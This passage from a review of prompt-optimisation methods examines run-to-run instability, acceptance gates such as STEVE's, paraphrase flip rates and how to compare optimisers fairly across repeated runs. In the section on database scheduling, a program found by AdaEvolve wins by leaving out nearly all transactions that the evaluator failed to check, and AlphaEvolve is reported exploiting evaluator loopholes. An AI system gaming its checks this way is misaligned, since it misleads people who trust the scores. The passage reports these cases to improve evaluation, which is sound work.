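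Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, tried a form of momentum that shows the optimiser model the last three criticisms and encourages it to give more weight to recent ones. Runs reached their final level sooner, but that level was lower and less stable than with a method that contrasts good and bad earlier prompts. They therefore left momentum out of their recommended combination, which limits how many sentences a rewrite can change and becomes more likely to reject rewrites that lower training accuracy as the run goes on. On MGSM, a multilingual set of maths problems, this combination averaged 86.7% with a standard deviation of 0.2 over three runs, while TextGrad averaged 61.8% with a standard deviation of 17.6. That difference in spread is too large to be chance, even with three runs. On the other two tasks used for training, the two methods' standard deviations differed by no more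 than half a point.

*C-MOP* (2026) describes another form of momentum, which groups similar criticisms from different rounds and gives older ones less weight. This method is meant to stop the prompt from going back and forth between opposite pieces of advice.

Evidence is mixed on whether a simpler change, using more examples per round, makes the loop steadier. *CROP* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewards short answers as well as correct ones. With one example per round, it produced the prompt "Solve the problem concisely.", which drops any request for reasoning. Using 128 examples per round was steadier with a strong optimiser model, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash it still led to a prompt that forbade explanations. In Ding and colleagues' runs with 100 examples per round, the criticism called for more detailed working in rounds 2 and 4, then for less in round 6.

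### STEVE's choice of examples and its acceptance gate

In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute instability to criticism of answers that were already correct and to rewrites that fix answers to hard questions but worsen answers to easy ones. STEVE builds on TextGrad and changes which examples the evaluator reads and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

Before the first round, the program collects the training examples that the starting prompt gets right. This "preservation pool" stays the same throughout the run. Each round then has these steps:

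1. Find failures: the executor answers the training examples under the current prompt, and the program draws four that it got wrong.
2. Criticise: the evaluator writes one criticism of what the four failures have in common.
3. Rewrite: the optimiser model writes three candidate prompts.
4. Check: the program scores each candidate on the four failures and on 20 examples drawn afresh from the preservation pool.
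5. Accept or reject: the program adopts the candidate with the highest value of $J$ if that value is above zero.

The value $J$ is

$$J=I-\lambda_t\max(0,R),\qquad \lambda_t=1.5+0.1\,t$$

where $I$ is the candidate's gain in accuracy on the four failures, $R$ is its loss in accuracy on the 20 preserved examples, and $t$ counts the rounds from zero. After 12 rounds, the program scores the starting prompt and all the adopted ones on a separate selection set and returns the best.

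The gate gets stricter as $\lambda_t$ grows. Suppose a candidate fixes one of the four failures, so $I=0.25$. In the first two rounds, it can lose up to three of the 20 preserved examples and still pass. It can lose up to two from the third round to the tenth, and only one in the last two rounds.

Even so, the gate is lenient when the current prompt is already good. If its accuracy is $a$, failures make up a share $1-a$ of all questions, and a rewrite raises overall accuracy only if

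$$I>\frac{a}{1-a}\,R$$

At 80% accuracy, the factor in front of $R$ is 4, but $\lambda_t$ only rises from 1.5 to 2.6. A first-round candidate that fixes one failure in four and breaks three successes in 20 would therefore pass, even though it gains 5 points on the hard questions and loses 12 on the others. This makes the final choice on the selection set an important safeguard.

Random variation also makes a candidate prompt more likely to be accepted. The current prompt failed all four hard examples, so a candidate can hardly do worse on them. If any rewording had a 20% chance of turning each failure into a success, 59% of candidates would appear to fix at least one.

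Checking three candidates on 24 examples requires 72 answers per round, not counting the search for failures. Xu and colleagues estimate that one run on Object Counting takes 2,298 executor calls and 80 calls for criticism and rewriting, and costs about four dollars.

### The evidence for STEVE

In the paper's opening example, a prompt started at 74.1% accuracy. One rewrite based on a failure raised it to 88.9%, while one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. The ablations, which remove or change parts of the method, show smaller effects. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions, and GPT-4o handled the other steps.

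| Version | GSM8K | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| STEVE | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Without the gate | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Criticism of successes and failures | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Criticism of successes only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |

Removing the gate lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points, which is two to four questions in tests of 100. Criticising both successes and failures lowered them more. But the scores for that version are identical to TextGrad's in the main comparison, so they probably come from ordinary TextGrad, which also lacks the gate. If so, the comparison can't separate the effect of leaving out the successes from the effects of STEVE's other changes.

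In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues tested STEVE and TextGrad on ten tasks, with three models as evaluator and optimiser. STEVE's average was higher than TextGrad's in 29 of the 30 settings and equal in the other. TextGrad ended below the starting prompt in five settings, and STEVE in none. The results are consistent, so STEVE probably produces better prompts on average. Some of the gain may come simply from writing and testing three candidates per round, because the comparison matched the number of rounds but not the number of model calls.

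Individual differences in these results are much less reliable. The starting prompt and the executor were the same whichever model wrote the criticism, so the starting score should have been the same too. But on a task about a table of penguins, with only 30 test questions, it was 80.8%, 66.2% and 63.5%. Across the ten tasks, the median gap between the highest and lowest starting scores was about 4 points. The gate's settings also had oddly large effects. Accuracy on Object Counting was 92.0% with five preserved examples per check, 95.7% with the default of 20, and 91.0% with 40. There is no obvious reason for 40 to be worse than 20, so this too may be mostly noise.

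Xu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Mini as the executor and GPT-5.4 in the other roles. The first two tasks come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and DS-1000 is a set of programming problems.

| Task | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 18.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Geometric Shapes | 24.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
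| DS-1000 | 27.5% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

The gains over the starting prompt show that optimisation can still help a newer model with hard puzzles. STEVE's lead over TextGrad is less certain. All the scores on the two puzzle tasks are even whole numbers, which is consistent with a single test on 50 questions. If so, its leads of 8 and 10 points there amount to four and five questions. On the larger tests, STEVE's lead was about one question out of 1,009 and four out of 800.

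None of this shows that repeated STEVE runs end closer together. Xu and colleagues averaged three runs in the main comparison but don't report the spread. They advise users to estimate the variance from two or three short runs before starting a full one.

### Why criticism of correct answers might do harm

STEVE's results seem to conflict with those of Melcer and colleagues, who found no significant harm from wrong answers in the feedback. Such answers make a correct reply look like a mistake, so their loop must have criticised many correct replies.

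One possible explanation is that the evaluator looks for faults even when a reply is marked correct, because STEVE's template still instructs it to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent". With nothing to fix, it may object to something harmless, such as the length of the reply. When the reference answer is wrong, the evaluator at least has an apparent failure to explain, and may recommend more careful reasoning.

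The answer format may matter even more. Melcer and colleagues kept their formatting instructions outside the text that the loop could change. In STEVE's experiments, most of the starting prompts include the required format for the last line, and a rewrite can remove or contradict it. A fall from 74.1% to 38.5% in one step could easily come from answers that the marking program can't read, or from a prompt that no longer asks for reasoning. Xu and colleagues don't test this explanation, though a simple test would be to repeat the experiment with the format instructions kept fixed.

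The conflict is also smaller than the opening example suggests. In the ablations, criticising only the successes changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.2 points. It didn't help, but it did little damage, perhaps because the program could return the starting prompt if the rewrites were worse.

### Over-specialisation and prompt growth

In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, repeated rewriting without the gate first raised accuracy to 88.9%, then lowered it to 73.2% after 12 steps. By then the prompt had more than 1,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues call this over-specialisation, meaning that the prompt accumulates rules for particular hard questions, and these rules interfere with answering easier ones.

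For example, after 12 steps on failures alone, a StrategyQA prompt includes an instruction to define what counts as a "project", with categories such as TV shows, films and spinoffs. This instruction almost certainly comes from a single question. Others are impossible to follow, such as checking the conclusion against "a known correct answer". The starting prompt required reasoning first and the answer on the last line, but the new one requires the answer first. That change alone could lower accuracy.

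Prompt growth isn't always harmful. In one of Ding and colleagues' runs, TextGrad expanded a prompt for TREC from 35 to 760 tokens, and test accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.8%. The useful part of the longer prompt is probably its definitions of the six categories, with examples. The prompt also recommends regular performance reviews and a log of past classifications, which are useless to a model that answers each question in a separate call.

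Much of the growth in prompt length comes after scores have stopped improving. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked prompt length and selection scores on three tasks. On HotpotQA and a task about financial formulas, most of the gain came from early revisions, but the prompts kept getting longer. On LiveBench-Math, scores improved overall but fluctuated, so later prompts were not always better.

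Limiting the length doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues instructed GEPA to be compact and capped its prompts at 1.2 times the starting prompt's length. The prompts got 38% shorter on average, but accuracy hardly changed on general-knowledge questions (from 89.6% to 89.4%) and rose from 68.6% to 71.0% on classifying tweets. Each figure comes from one run. *TextReg* (2026) likewise found that REVOLVE's prompts were about as compact as its own but did worse on tasks that differed from the training data.

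TextReg limits how far each edit can change the prompt's meaning. Removing the limit raised accuracy on the training tasks from 88.8% to 90.1%, but the prompts transferred less well to other tasks. A developer who expects the questions to stay the same may prefer the more specialised prompt.

Checking old abilities is a more direct remedy than limiting length, and STEVE isn't the only method that does this. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) describes a gate for prompts that must learn a series of tasks. The gate accepts a rewrite only if it improves on both the training batch and a separate selection set. Even so, repeated rewriting can overwrite instructions that earlier tasks needed, and the gate can't detect the loss if the selection examples all come from the current task. STEVE's preservation pool has a similar gap. It contains only questions that the starting prompt answered correctly,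 so a later rewrite can undo an improvement made during the run without failing any question in the pool.

### Prompts that survive rewording

Stability can also mean that a prompt keeps giving the same answers when someone rewords it. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, work on extracting information from medical records, where hospitals and software suppliers often adapt one another's prompts. Their loop measures the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change when a model paraphrases the prompt. With three paraphrases and $N$ examples, it is

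$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\hat y_i^{(0)}\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(0)}$ is the prediction for example $i$ under the original prompt, $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction under paraphrase $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ. The loop shows the optimiser model both wrong answers and answers that flip. It then selects the candidate with the best score, which weights accuracy and a low flip rate equally. Each candidate needs four answers per example instead of one.

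The experiments covered three tasks and three models, with three runs for each combination. The tasks were to judge whether a patient's chart contained enough information for a doctor's request, to judge whether a model's reply was correct, and to identify the type of multiple sclerosis in a note. Compared with selecting for accuracy alone, the combined score lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations, and the average fell from 20.8% to 13.4%. Accuracy fell in seven combinations, and the average dropped from 71.7% to 68.0%.

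The largest improvement in stability was for Llama 4 Maverick on the chart task, where the flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%. It is also the least convincing, because accuracy on this yes-or-no question fell from 63.3% to 52.7%, and a prompt that made the model always answer yes would have a flip rate of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a better result when judging replies, with the flip rate falling from 8.9% to 1.8% and accuracy falling by 2.7 points. But these figures come from the same 50 examples that the loop used to select prompts, so they probably overstate both the accuracy and the improvement in flip rate.

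The experiment gives little evidence that a low flip rate makes runs more alike. With the combined score, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was smaller in five cases and larger in four. A low flip rate could in principle help, because two runs that end with differently worded versions of the same instructions would then score about the same.

### Lower spread and higher accuracy

Showing that a method makes the loop steadier requires repeating whole runs, reporting the spread of results, comparing against a baseline with the same budget, and testing on examples not used in the optimisation. None of the four methods with detailed results meets all these requirements.

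| Method | Runs per setting | Spread reported | Same budget as baseline | Separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-based momentum | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DLPO | 3 | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| STEVE | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy and flip rate | 3 | Yes | No, extra answers for paraphrases | No |

The tests of SWORD in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* included more runs than any of these. Over ten runs on a task about mask-wearing, the spread in SWORD's prediction error was only 0.0017, and the paper concludes that users can rely on a single run. That may be true for this task, but other optimisers' spreads have differed several-fold between tasks, so it isn't safe to assume that a single run is enough for a new task. SWORD's error was also 0.0014 lower than that of a version that changed only the prompts, a difference that was statistically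 significant (p = 0.023) but hardly matters in practice.

A small spread can also mean that the optimiser did nothing. Ding and colleagues tested TextGrad with its usual rule of restoring the previous prompt when a rewrite scores worse. In the runs they examined, it returned the starting prompt on every task. Its standard deviations on the six tasks were between 0 and 0.55 points, and on most tasks they were smaller than those of any version with momentum. The remaining variation probably came from the API, since scores for the same prompt could differ by about a point at temperature 0.

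On TREC, this version averaged 77.4% with a standard deviation of 0.55, TextGrad without the rule averaged 81.9% with 1.53, and promptwise momentum averaged 83.4% with 2.02. For a developer who needs at least 80% from a single run, promptwise momentum is the safest of the three, despite having the largest spread. If the results are normally distributed, it would fall short about 5% of the time, TextGrad about 10%, and this version almost always.

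## What repeated runs show about comparisons between optimisers

Researchers often compare optimisers by running each one once and reporting the final scores. The better optimiser can easily score lower in such a comparison. Even with many runs, which optimiser is better can depend on whether the user cares about the average run, the worst run or the best of several.

### Average, worst and best of several runs

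Suppose five runs of optimiser A end with prompts whose true accuracies are 60%, 62%, 65%, 66% and 77%, and five runs of optimiser B end at 67%, 67%, 68%, 68% and 70%. (Both optimisers are invented.)

| Result | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| Worst of five | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Expected best of two | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| Expected best of three | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| Best of five | 77.0% | 70.0% |

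B is the better choice for a single run because it has the better average and no bad runs, but A is better for someone who can run it three times and reliably identify the best prompt.

The expected best of two is an average over all ten pairs of A's runs. The run at 77% is the better one in four pairs, 66% in three, 65% in two and 62% in one, which gives 69.8%. In general, if $x_{(1)}\leq\dots\leq x_{(n)}$ are the results of $n$ runs in ascending order, the expected best of $k$ is

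$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ runs in which the $i$-th result is the highest. As $k$ approaches $n$, the estimate depends more and more on the top run. If A's best run had ended at 67% instead of 77%, its expected best of three would drop from 72.5% to 66.5%.

With one run of each optimiser, B scores higher in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, A scores 77% and appears better by at least seven points. Real differences between optimisers are usually smaller. If one optimiser is better by 1 point on average and both have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the better one scores higher in a single run of each 59% of the time. With ten runs of each, it has the higher average 77% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 49 runs of each.

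Liu and colleagues found that their optimiser, ESPO, beat GEPA by 0.79 points on HotpotQA and 1.29 on PUPA. They report both results as ties because the leads were within one standard deviation across runs. This is reasonable, since with three runs of each optimiser and equal standard deviations, a gap of one standard deviation is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference.

### Forty runs of program search

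The most detailed study of how rankings change with the number of runs is about programs rather than prompts. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three search strategies in which GPT-5 Mini repeatedly rewrites a program and an evaluator scores it. They ran each strategy 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, then calculated the expected best score for every number of runs from 1 to 40 and every number of iterations up to 200.

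On Cloudcast, the task of planning how to broadcast data cheaply, the order changed completely. The scores are in thousandths, and higher is better.

| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

EvoX had the lowest average but the best single run. It also overtook AdaEvolve on a geometry problem about triangles. On the other three tasks, the same strategy came first with 40 runs as with one.

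The ranking at 40 runs is less certain than it looks. There is only one way to choose 40 runs out of 40, so each strategy's score is its best run. EvoX ranks first on Cloudcast because of a single program, and another 40 runs might not produce one as good. Oved and colleagues also resampled the runs to estimate how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full one. That calculation treats the full budget's ranking as correct in each resample, so it doesn't measure how reliable the full ranking is.

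The optimisers also differed in how best to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. On a scheduling task called PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 iterations. The choice hardly mattered for EvoX, though, because the best of 40 full-length runs scored 26.256 and the average was 26.254.

### A winning program that skipped the work

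More runs also exposed a flaw in the scoring of another task. Programs had to choose an order for 100 database transactions, and a shorter total time earned a higher score. The evaluator checked that the order contained no errors but not that it included every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads and scored 21,277, more than four times the best score of any other strategy. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions in one workload, and only EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction.

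Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. A researcher with three runs would have had only a 15% chance of seeing it.

The flaw probably also decided the ranking for a single run. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both runs that exploited the flaw scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last. Its best run length on this task was only 40 iterations, but that may reflect how early the exploit appeared rather than how quickly the strategy finds good schedules.

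The arithmetic of averages and best runs is the same for prompts as for programs. In both cases, a longer search also risks finding a flaw in the scoring, such as an answer checker that accepts a reply listing every option. But the evidence about the three strategies doesn't carry over to prompts. On Cloudcast and PRISM, a program gets the same score every time, and that score is what the researchers want to improve. A prompt's score on a small selection set is noisy, and the prompt has to work on new questions.

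### When variation is useful

Varied results can be an advantage, as they were for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. For one problem, an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, they compared 50 runs using a cheap language model with 20 using an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its price was about 15 times lower for input and 30 times lower for output. If the calls were of similar length, its total cost was roughly 7 to 15 times lower. Running the cheapest model many times was the most cost-effective way to beat the published result, and cost a few dollars in total.

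This strategy works only if a single run has some chance of finding a solution. On a harder problem, about sets of points known as Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's different suggestions led the search in new directions.

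Keeping the best run makes sense here because a program can check a mathematical construction. If one run in 50 beats the record, it sets a new record, even if the run was lucky. But the check has to be sound. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators, for instance when an evaluator tested only separate points for a condition that had to hold everywhere.

With prompts, the winner's curse also affects the choice among finished runs, so repeated runs help only if the final comparison is accurate enough. Suppose that five final prompts have true accuracies of about 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that their scoring errors are independent. Choosing the top scorer on 50 examples then improves true accuracy by only 0.8 points on average over the mean of the five, compared with 2.0 points when choosing on 1,000 fresh examples. A developer who compares the five runs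 on only 50 examples therefore gets little for the cost of the extra runs.

A cheaper optimiser model may also save less money in prompt optimisation than in AlphaEvolve, because most model calls in a loop such as TextGrad's score prompts rather than write them.

### The chess benchmark

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompt optimisers on eight models, with three runs per combination. One optimiser didn't work with one of the models, which left 141 runs. Each run started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The test had 559 puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move. The optimisers that needed a model to write prompts used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

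The table gives average accuracy for four of the models and four of the optimisers. BootstrapFewShot leaves the instruction unchanged and adds examples that the model has solved.

| Model | Starting prompt | BootstrapFewShot | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 23.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% | prompt unchanged |
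| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 14.6% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 9.4% |

No optimiser was best on every model. GEPA had the highest average on four models and SIMBA on three, while none improved GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. BootstrapFewShot raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5. Its examples show a move without any reasoning, which may have discouraged Luna from working through the position. On Flash Lite, SIMBA beat GEPA by 6.9 points, about 11 times the standard error of the difference. But SIMBA led a random search over sets of examples by only 0.7 points on the same model, less than one standard error.

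Lesort and colleagues marked an improvement over the starting prompt as significant if its one-sided p-value was below 0.05. They marked 14 of the 43 combinations in which at least one run changed the prompt. If no optimiser had any effect, about two of the 43 would be marked by chance, so most of the 14 improvements are probably real. But they didn't correct for the number of tests, so the table doesn't show which ones are.

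The Holm correction deals with this by requiring the smallest of 43 p-values to be below 0.05/43, the next below 0.05/42, and so on. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. When the correction is applied to the published averages and standard deviations, only two of the 14 improvements clearly pass, BootstrapFewShot and SIMBA on Flash Lite. Two more, random example search on Flash Lite and GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Pro, are so close to the limit that rounding in the published figures could change the result. A milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, keeps about eight. With only three runs, a real improvement of 1 or 2 points will often fail a strict test.

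The comparison also used each optimiser's recommended settings instead of giving each an equal number of calls. GEPA could use about 3,400 scored answers per run, while BootstrapFewShot needs only enough to collect a few successful examples. The results are useful to someone who plans to use those settings, but they can't show which method does better with the same number of calls.

### Simple search as a baseline

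Much of a complicated optimiser's success may come from something simple, such as generating many candidates and keeping the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this for program search in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their simplest baseline samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. Another gives the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score.

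Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two less elaborate baselines on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the other baseline did so on six. The results show that ShinkaEvolve had no large, consistent advantage, but the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which is too few to show that the baselines are better.

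The instructions can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of 26 circles in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, but in only one of three runs without them. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2 even in a one-sided test), but it is a good reason to give competing methods the same hints.

Another of their experiments is closer to prompt optimisation because its scores were noisy. The methods designed sequences of model calls for solving AIME problems, and GPT-4.1 Nano answered the questions. With three evaluations per problem, independent sampling seemed to be the best of the search methods, but after ten evaluations, the probability that ShinkaEvolve's result would beat the baseline's in a single evaluation was 0.49. All the search methods did worse than a handwritten sequence that asks the model the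 same question several times and takes the most common answer. Re-evaluating the most promising designs before choosing one largely solved the problem, and independent sampling then found a design about as good as a vote among ten answers.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, applied this kind of baseline to prompt optimisation. In each round of the method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), a model writes a prompt from a few random examples of the task. DCPS scores the prompt on a fixed selection set and keeps it if it beats the current best. It never gives the model earlier prompts or their failures, so it has no textual gradient. The table gives test accuracy with GPT-4.1 Mini. The HoVer task is to check claims against several documents.

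| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | DCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| HoVer | 40.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| IFBench | 48.1% | 51.2% | 49.8% | 51.5% |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8% | 57.3% | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Average | 50.2% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

DCPS had the same average as GEPA with 55% fewer model runs and 32% lower cost. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, perhaps because criticism helps to locate mistakes in longer reasoning. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of criticism from that of the rest of GEPA's search.

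The exact tie depends on which budgets the table includes. DCPS first scored 45.7% on HoVer with 620 model runs. Chen judged this budget too small and used a search with 7,068 runs, slightly more than GEPA had. With the original result, DCPS's average would be 59.6%, 1.5 points behind GEPA. The table also leaves out a longer search on HotpotQA that reached 63.7%, which would have raised DCPS's average to 61.9%, 0.8 points ahead of GEPA. When several DCPS runs were available, Chen reported the one with the highest selection score. This is a best-of-several result, even though Chen didn't use the test scores to choose it. Chen therefore says that the single runs don't establish a "statistically resolved ranking".

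More search could make the result worse. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised selection scores but lowered test accuracy. The largest gap between selection and test scores was on IFBench, where the chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the selection set and 51.5% on the test. Chen describes this as the winner's curse, but luck can't explain all of the 45-point gap. The budget corresponds to 20 prompts scored on 30 examples each. If all 20 were equally good, the highest score would be only about 17 points too high, even if scores were as noisy as possible. The test questions were probably harder than the selection questions or of a different kind.

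Chen's other experiment removes the training step from StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without training, accuracy on standard text classification was 0.4 points higher, with a 95% interval from 2.0 lower to 2.3 higher. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, training added 1.8 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.7. Each version's score is the best test score among five final prompts. This favours whichever version produces more varied prompts, although Chen argues that it doesn't affect the comparison because the rule is the same for both.

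### Equal budgets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, limited six optimisers to 250 scored answers per run. They ran each optimiser three times on every combination of five models and seven tasks, for 630 runs in total. Their own optimiser, BudgetAPO, measures how noisy a task is and then scores every prompt on the same 10 to 30 examples. It averaged 63.5%, while the five existing methods were close together, averaging between 59.8% and 61.5%. Second place changed from model to model.

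BudgetAPO's lead over each rival remained significant after the Holm correction. The test treats the 35 combinations of model and task as independent, although results on the same task are likely to be related. Still, BudgetAPO had a higher average than OPRO and MIPROv2 on all seven tasks, so its advantage at this budget is probably real.

Methods need different amounts of budget to get started, so an equal budget may not be fair. GEPA first scores the starting prompt on the selection set, which had 300 examples on most of the tasks. With a budget of 250 answers, it often couldn't finish this step, and it returned the starting prompt in 86% of runs. The table shows how the averages changed with the budget for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models tested. GrIPS edits phrases in the prompt directly, and aPSF revises one component of the prompt at a time.

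| Optimiser | 200 answers | 250 answers | 300 answers | 350 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 65.7% | 65.2% | 66.2% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| aPSF | 65.2% | 62.4% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| GEPA | 59.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 65.1% |
| OPRO | 62.7% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| GrIPS | 59.4% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 59.3% |

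GEPA rose from fifth place to third when the budget increased from 300 answers to 350. BudgetAPO led aPSF by 2.8 points at 250 answers, the budget of the main comparison, but by less than a point at 200 and 300. The dip in aPSF's score at 250 answers came largely from a programming task, where its three runs had a standard deviation of 14 points.

Runs that return the starting prompt belong in an optimiser's average, because a user who pays for one gets no improvement. Marchenko and Somov left such runs out of their pool of final prompts, which is reasonable for comparing different prompts. But GEPA returned the starting prompt in five of its nine runs on their contradictions task, so the four remaining prompts don't show what a typical run achieves. Other runs change the prompt without improving it. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), the test score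 did not rise in 17 of 54 runs. Thirteen of these were on IFEval, an instruction-following test on which the starting prompt already scored about 91%.

On GPT-OSS-20B with a budget of 500 answers, BudgetAPO, GEPA, aPSF and MIPROv2 scored within 0.3 points of one another. At a budget of 250 answers, BudgetAPO's average over the seven tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repetitions. If the other optimisers varied as much, each optimiser would have to be run about 140 times on all seven tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points.

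## Checks to make before trusting an optimised prompt

Most developers don't need 140 runs, because one careful test can show whether a particular prompt is better than the one they would otherwise use. Showing that an optimiser works in general also requires repeated runs.

### Testing one prompt

A sound test has five steps:

1. Freeze: the developer stops editing the prompt and fixes everything else that can change the answers, including the model version, the temperature, the limit on reply length and the code that reads the answers.
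2. Choose the comparisons: the new prompt competes with the starting prompt and with a fixed-prompt baseline, a competent prompt that someone wrote once, without optimisation.
3. Find new items: none of the test items has played any part in feedback or selection.
4. Repeat the calls: every prompt answers every item several times. The prompts take turns, so that a change on the provider's side affects all of them.
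5. Calculate the gain: the developer compares the prompts item by item and reports a 95% interval.

The fixed-prompt baseline matters because many runs start from a one-sentence prompt, which is easy to beat. If the optimised prompt beats the starting prompt but not the baseline, someone could have done as well by spending an hour writing a prompt by hand.

For the interval, let $d_i$ be the difference between two prompts' average scores on item $i$. If these differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$ over $n$ items, the interval is

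$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose the variance per item is 0.15 with one answer each, and 0.06 of that comes from random variation between answers to the same item. Averaging four answers per item reduces that part to 0.015 and the total to 0.105. With 400 items, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a measured gain of 6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 9.2.

Four answers to the same item are not independent, so treating four answers to each of 400 items as 1,600 independent results would give a standard error of 1.0 and an interval that is much too narrow. A standard error of 1.0 would be correct for 1,600 different items tested once each, so new items improve the estimate more than repeated calls when a developer can get them.

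Some models vary more than others when the same prompt is tested repeatedly. Lesort and colleagues tested their starting prompt three times on the chess puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned identical outputs each time, while the accuracy of Muse Spark 1.2 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

With a variance of 0.15 per item, a test needs about 1,300 items to have an 80% chance of confirming a real gain of 3 points, far more than the 64 that Hu and Tang used for their audit. It also helps to decide before the test how large a gain would be worth having, since optimised prompts often cost more to use. On the chess puzzles, optimised prompts made answers more expensive for every model except Muse Spark.

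### Testing an optimiser

Zhang and colleagues distinguish how well the winner of one finished search scored from how well the optimiser's prompt should do on average if someone ran it again. They write the second quantity as

$$\theta(B)=\mathbb E\big[\mu\big(W,\hat a(B;D)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the sample of examples that the optimiser works with, $\hat a(B;D)$ is the prompt it returns with budget $B$, $W$ is a new question and $\mu$ is the prompt's average score on that question. The expectation averages over new questions, over the optimiser's random choices and over $D$ itself. It is easy to forget about $D$. If every run uses the same 50 selection examples, changing the seed doesn't show what would have happened with a different 50.

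A test of an optimiser therefore has these steps:

1. Plan: the researcher fixes the settings, the number of runs and the main comparison before the first run.
2. Repeat: each run goes all the way from starting prompt to final prompt, with a new seed and no cached replies.
3. Redraw: each run gets its own random draw of training and selection examples.
4. Test: the starting prompt and every final prompt answer the same held-out items.
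5. Report: the researcher gives the gain of every run, the average, the standard deviation and the share of runs that ended worse than the start.

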